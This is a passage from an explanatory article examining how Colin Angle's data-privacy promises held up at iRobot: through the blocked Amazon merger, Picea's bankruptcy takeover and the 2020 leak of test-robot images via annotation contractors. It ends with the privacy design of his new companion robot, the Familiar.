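The FTC demanded more information about Amazon's planned purchase of iRobot on 19 September 2022, and the European Commission opened an in-depth investigation on 6 July 2023. The House Oversight Committee's *Comer Probes FTC’s Questionable Consultation with Foreign Officials to Block iRobot/Amazon Merger* (2024) cites reports from 18 January 2024 that the Commission had told Amazon it would block the purchase. The companies abandoned the deal on 29 January. Angle stepped down as chief executive the same day, and iRobot announced that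 it would cut about 350 jobs, nearly a third of its staff.

The regulators' concerns were about competition. The European Commission worried that Amazon would make it harder for rival robot vacuums to reach customers through its online shop, for instance by showing them less prominently. The FTC never sued. After the deal collapsed, it said it had examined whether Amazon would favour its own products, and it mentioned consumer privacy among the possible effects, but nobody ruled on whether Amazon should have the maps.

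Angle still disputes the competition case. In TechCrunch's *'It felt so wrong'*, he says that iRobot's share of the European market was only 12% and falling, and that the leading competitor had entered the market just three years earlier. That is a fair point about Europe, but Carpenter put iRobot's US share at about 75% in 2022.

### Bankruptcy and Picea

iRobot had borrowed $200 million from the investment firm Carlyle in 2023 to keep going while it waited for Amazon. It never recovered. Shenzhen Picea Robotics, which manufactured Roombas and to which iRobot owed a good deal of money, took over the loan in late 2025. iRobot filed for bankruptcy on 14 December under a plan agreed in advance, which gave Picea all of the company's shares and left the existing shareholders with nothing.

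The way Picea took over iRobot matters for customers' data. American bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal information as an asset. If a sale would break the company's privacy policy, the court must appoint an independent privacy ombudsman and hold a hearing before approving the sale. But Picea acquired the company itself, so iRobot could keep the data under its new owner. The takeover didn't require selling any maps, so it kept to the letter of Angle's most famous promise, not to sell customers' data.

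A different party could now alter the rules. The promise never to sell does not keep the maps from Picea, so any barrier has to come from iRobot's own arrangements or from a government. China's National Intelligence Law also obliges Chinese organisations to assist state intelligence work, so customers who worry about official access have a second government to consider. This is a reason for caution, but it is not evidence that Picea has misused anything.

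This is the hardest objection to Angle's platform to answer with a promise, even a sincere one. Someone who agreed to a map in 2018 was trusting a Massachusetts company that Angle ran, and seven years later the same agreement applied to a company that a Chinese manufacturer owned. Customers who dislike the change can ask iRobot to delete their data. Mozilla warned that removing the app usually isn't enough, and the 2023 policy allowed iRobot to keep data it had already anonymized.

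## Did the promises hold, and what did Angle change afterwards?

The hardest test of Angle's promises came on December 19, 2022, while Amazon was still trying to buy iRobot. MIT Technology Review reported that day that photographs taken by Roombas in people's homes, including one of a woman on the toilet, had ended up on Facebook.

### How the pictures got out

The photographs came from development versions of the Roomba j7, the model that recognises socks and pet waste. Software learns to do this through data annotation, in which people label the objects in a great many images. Eileen Guo, who reported the story, explained the route the pictures took in Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online* (2023):

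1. In 2020, development robots recorded images inside homes and sent them to iRobot's servers. The homes were in North America, Europe and Asia.
2. iRobot shared the images with Scale AI, a data annotation company in San Francisco.
3. Gig workers in Venezuela labelled the objects in them for Scale AI.
4. Some of the workers posted screenshots in private groups on Facebook and the chat app Discord.

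MIT Technology Review obtained 15 of these screenshots, according to PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022). AdGuard's *This sucks* describes most of them as dull pictures of doorways, shelves and kitchen cabinets. But several showed the woman from different angles, sometimes with her face visible, and another showed a boy, who Guo thought was eight or nine, on the floor looking straight into the camera.

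Guo told Marketplace that the workers meant no harm and wanted help identifying strange shapes in homes very different from those in Venezuela. She also said the screenshot of the woman on the toilet had a note to labellers not to tag it, because it was only there for context.

### Angle's reply

Angle answered on LinkedIn with *Building Smart Robots Requires Responsible Development*. He wrote that iRobot deeply regretted the leak and had alerted the employee and the other data collector affected. His defence had five main points:

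- No customer's robot took the pictures. Development robots have hardware and software that the robots on sale lack.
- The people using them were "paid data collectors and employees".
- Each robot carried a neon green sticker reading "video recording in progress."
- Participants "are informed and acknowledge how the data will be collected".
- An annotation company had leaked the images, and iRobot was ending its contract and investigating.

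The point about customers matters most, and it seems to be true. Guo said she began her investigation worried that iRobot was training its software on customers' images, and was a little relieved to find that it wasn't.

"Paid" overstates what some participants received. iRobot recruited testers through Betabound, a platform that tells its members they will not be paid. Those who spoke to MIT Technology Review had received gift cards worth $30 to $120 for running the robot several times a week over several weeks. iRobot said that not all its collectors came from Betabound and that payment varied with the work.

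The last point blames the supplier too much. Scale AI's workers posted the screenshots, but iRobot had decided to send out pictures that showed people's faces. One reader made much the same complaint under Angle's post. Guo found that iRobot objected to the pictures being online but not to contractors seeing people's faces.

### What the testers had agreed to

MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) reports that nearly a dozen people who took part in iRobot's data collection between 2019 and 2022 contacted the magazine after the first story. They felt that the company had misled them. iRobot had refused to show the magazine its consent agreements, citing "legal reasons", but the testers had kept copies.

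Half a dozen of them shared similar versions of a "global test agreement for development robots", about 1,300 words long. It let iRobot use their video and images for several purposes, "including machine learning and object detection". In it, iRobot also said it would vet outside suppliers and bind them to "strict confidentiality". None of the agreements the magazine saw mentioned that other people would look at the pictures.

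Someone who knows how companies train this kind of software could have guessed that people would tag the videos. Igor, who works in IT for a bank, understood this and thought iRobot had disclosed the recording responsibly. Greg, an engineer at a software company who had tested more than 50 products, expected people to check the occasional difficult case, but he didn't expect so much human review. Others admitted they had only skimmed the terms. Several Americans were surprised that their data had gone abroad, since the agreement warned only participants outside the United States about foreign servers.

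Angle could be right that participants knew how iRobot would *collect* the data, because most of the shock was about what happened to it afterwards. Even Igor objected to controls so weak that a contractor could export the images.

iRobot's spokesman, James Baussmann, replied that tests which gathered images for annotation had their own specific terms. He also said the company could not be sure that these testers had taken part in the work behind the leak. That is a fair caution, and the woman in the photograph may have signed something clearer. iRobot could have settled the question by publishing the terms.

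The experts who read the agreements for MIT Technology Review thought that testers not reading them was only part of the problem. Ben Winters, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, said that "even if you do read it, you still don't get clarity." Jessica Vitak, who studies consent at the University of Maryland, wanted people to be told, before they decided, how things might go wrong. In *A Roomba photographed a woman on the toilet* (Pringle, 2023), Mhairi Aitken, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, was harsher about terms and conditions in general, saying that companies make them hard to understand on purpose.

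### One signature for a whole household

Albert Fox Cahn, who runs the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, raised a problem that clearer wording would not solve. He said the agreement left one person to "unilaterally affirm the consent of every person within the home", although everyone who lived there was at risk.

iRobot's answer was to encourage participants to clear anything sensitive out of the robot's way, "including children". That might work for a pile of bank statements. It is much harder with a curious eight-year-old who lives in the house, and Cahn pointed out that nobody can control where everyone is while a robot drives about. A parent can usually agree to things on a young child's behalf, but a tester can't do so for a partner or a babysitter. Deirdre Mulligan, a professor at UC Berkeley, argued that a company in charge of the data could not "offload all responsibility"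 onto the employees and volunteers who collected it.

iRobot already had a better way to protect the rest of the household. The company told Marketplace that the j-series robots on sale immediately deleted any image in which they detected a person. This protects the babysitter without anyone having to sign anything, provided the robot detects her. The development robots could have provided much the same protection by blurring faces before sending images.

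### Which promise broke?

The leak did not break Angle's promise never to sell data. Sending pictures to a company to have them labelled is not selling them.

Angle's claim that "none of the images ever leave the robot" is more complicated. He made it in 2017 in IEEE Spectrum's *iRobot CEO Colin Angle on privacy and robots in the home*, in answer to a question about the Roomba 980, and the leak gives no reason to think it was false of customers' 980s. It was never true of the development robots, which existed to send images to iRobot. But Angle repeated the claim on a podcast in 2019, in such general terms that a listener would not have guessed there was an exception. Greg unboxed his test robot that December.

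By the time of the leak, the promise to customers had also loosened from "none" to a reasonable opt-in system. With permission, a j7 could photograph an obstacle and send the picture to the owner's phone. iRobot could see the picture only if the owner chose to share it, and unshared pictures disappeared after 30 days, according to the Mozilla Foundation. Angle wrote in his reply that iRobot was not yet training its software on customers' pictures but would do so in the future.

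The promise that failed was to protect any data iRobot shared. Angle had made it to customers, and the testers had a written version. Greg called the leak "a clear breach of the agreement". The legal position is less certain, because iRobot had promised to vet its suppliers and bind them to confidentiality, and it may have done both. The protection still didn't work, and iRobot ended the contract only after a journalist asked about the pictures, about two years after the robots took them.

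iRobot also handled the aftermath badly. It said it had notified the people in the 15 images, but it did not answer when MIT Technology Review asked whether it would tell its other testers. The testers who contacted the magazine had heard nothing from the company. This was a strange choice for a chief executive who considered trust "make or break", especially since at least one tester had liked the robot enough to buy one.

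iRobot's record with customers was better. In Consumer Reports' *Is Your Robotic Vacuum Sharing Data About You?*, which scored vacuums on more than 70 indicators, iRobot was the only company to earn an Excellent rating for data security. Mozilla says that Consumer Reports ranked its vacuums the most private and secure in 2021. On privacy alone the rating was only Good, level with five competitors, and no company got high marks because their explanations of what they collected were too vague.

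These are good reasons to think iRobot looked after customers' data, but the reviewers assessed products on sale. The Roomba i3, which passed Mozilla's 2022 security test, did not use a camera to recognise obstacles. Consumer Reports gave iRobot credit for limiting and monitoring its own employees' access to user information, but the leak came from another company's workers. Mozilla, which had put Roombas on its "Best Of" list year after year, wrote that the leak was not "Best Of" behaviour and rated iRobot's track record as average.

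### A robot that watches people instead of floors

Angle's next robot needs to know much more about the people it lives with. He unveiled it on 4 May 2026 at a Wall Street Journal conference in New York. He co-founded the company behind it, Familiar Machines & Magic, with Ira Renfrew and Chris Jones, iRobot's former technology chief. The robot, called a Familiar, walks on four legs, has a soft, touch-sensitive coat, and looks roughly like a bear. Instead of cleaning, it is meant to do what Angle calls "emotional work", such as greeting people when they come home, keeping them company in the kitchen, and nudging them to take a walk after too long on their phones.

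To do this, the robot has to watch and listen. Angle told Koetsier, in *Roomba CEO’s new home robot*, that it has stereo cameras, rangefinders, a microphone array and speech-to-text software. These feed a model with a personality, an emotional state and a memory. The model updates the robot's goals about once a second, and a faster system turns the goals into movement. In *Inside Colin Angle’s bid to build companion robots*, Crowe (2026) reports that the robot interprets facial expressions, gestures and tone of voice. It also learns the routines of its owner, whom the company calls its "guardian".

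While the Roomba needed to locate the kitchen, a Familiar is supposed to detect that you came home from work in a bad mood and remember what cheered you up last time. Angle told Koetsier that the company had to be as careful about privacy as iRobot was with the Roomba, "but even more so".

Angle's main safeguard is to keep the data on the robot. "All compute is done onboard," he told Koetsier. "We don't stream video or audio to the cloud." Sharing is optional, and he said of users who agree to it, "They can opt out anytime, and we delete their data." The robot also doesn't talk. It uses sounds and movement instead, partly because the company, he said, was not yet fully comfortable with conversational AI.

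Fox News reports that the company says the robot stores its data on the device and lets the user decide when to share any with the cloud. The robot should also work without an internet connection, although its owner might not get new features.

### Can a machine keep a promise better than a company?

Keeping data on the robot protects privacy better than a promise to handle it responsibly. If Familiar Machines & Magic has no copy of a family's data, a contractor can't post it on Facebook, and a buyer like Picea would not acquire it along with the company's shares.

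But most of this limit is software that the company writes. A robot with cameras, microphones and an internet connection can start sending out video after a software update. iRobot's promise about images loosened in a similar way, when the company released a new model with a useful feature that required pictures to leave the robot. The strongest protection in the design is therefore the ability to work offline, because the owner can disconnect the robot without having to trust anyone. The promise to delete shared data is the weakest, because it depends on the company to keep it, as iRobot's promise did.

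Some of the company's plans will also make it harder to keep data in the home. Angle told Koetsier that care for older people was a "huge" opportunity, and mentioned activity monitoring. A daughter in another city can only find out whether her mother got up this morning if that information leaves the house. He told TechRadar, in *'This is the robot I wanted to build forever'*, that home surveillance was not "a launch feature", which doesn't rule out adding it later.

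Familiar Machines & Magic's press release, *Roomba Pioneer Colin Angle Unveils New Venture* (2026), describes a platform that "improves through real-world use". Some of this learning can happen inside each robot. Crowe reports that the company trained the robot's behaviour on thousands of short stories, which need no cameras in anybody's home. But if engineers want to know why a robot mistook grief for boredom, for example, they will need examples from customers who share them or from testers with development robots. The data that leaked in 2020 came from testers, and Angle did not tell Koetsier, Crowe or TechRadar who would record or label such examples this time.

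Outsiders can't yet check much of this. Journalists have seen a video and a prototype on a stage, and in August 2026 the company still expected to start selling the robot in 2027. Until then, reviewers can't buy one and watch what it sends over the internet, as Consumer Reports did with vacuum cleaners. In May, the company itself didn't know which AI models the finished robot would use. "Every month, there's a best model," Angle told TechRadar. The press release says the company has "established clear data governance guardrails", but it doesn't describe them. Fox News advised buyers to find out what the robot records, how long it keeps the data, who can see it and how to delete it.

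The household problem also remains. A Familiar that identifies and remembers family members will build a record of people who never chose to own one. On-device storage keeps that record from strangers, but it may do nothing to stop a parent from seeing a teenager's record, or a husband from seeing his wife's. Angle's offer to delete shared data was addressed to "users".

### Trusting something you are fond of

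Salon's *AI-enabled pets are here. Does anyone want them?* (2026) asks whether a Familiar would serve its owner's interests or its manufacturer's. It argues that a product made for emotional bonding needs to earn more trust than an ordinary gadget, and that technology companies have mostly become open about data only when the law required it.

Researchers worried about this combination long before Angle's robot. The media scholar Luke Stark argued that the more warmly people feel about a device, the more they lower their guard about privacy, as The Conversation's *Super cute home robots are coming* reports. *Emotional intelligence comes at a cost*, a 2017 article from Victoria University of Wellington, similarly describes people giving up careful decisions about privacy for a brief feeling of companionship. Neither is evidence about the Familiar, but the mechanism is plausible, since people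 might feel guiltier about refusing data to a robot that nuzzles them than to a thermostat.

In Electronic Design's *Jibo prompts concerns about the illusion of companionship*, about an earlier home robot, the MIT professor Sherry Turkle warned that children were especially susceptible to "preprogrammed bids for attachment". She also found it unsettling to encourage them to confide in machines that passed on what they said. The design of Angle's robot, the Familiar, partly addresses the worry about confiding, since the robot neither asks questions aloud nor sends recordings away by default, but it does nothing about the worry over attachment. The Familiar learns which of its behaviours people respond to, and Angle told Koetsier that it could help with children.

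Renfrew answered the charge of attachment in BBC Science Focus' *The AI experts behind this adorable robot say it's not a pet* (2026), saying that the robot had no screen, no feed, no notifications and "no business model that profits from your ...". This would remove one of the worst incentives of social media. But the product still relies on attachment. Angle told Koetsier that a robot with a relationship to its guardian has more influence to encourage healthy behaviour. The same influence could lead someone to leave data sharing on or to keep paying. Angle has compared the cost of ownership to that of a pet without giving a price, and pets cost money every month. If a Familiar comes with a subscription, the company will profit from people not wanting to part with it.

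Renfrew's test of success is whether people end up "more connected to your life, not more attached to the machine." It is a good test, but Renfrew did not explain how the company would apply it. If the data really does stay on the robot, the company will have to ask users whether it has had that effect.
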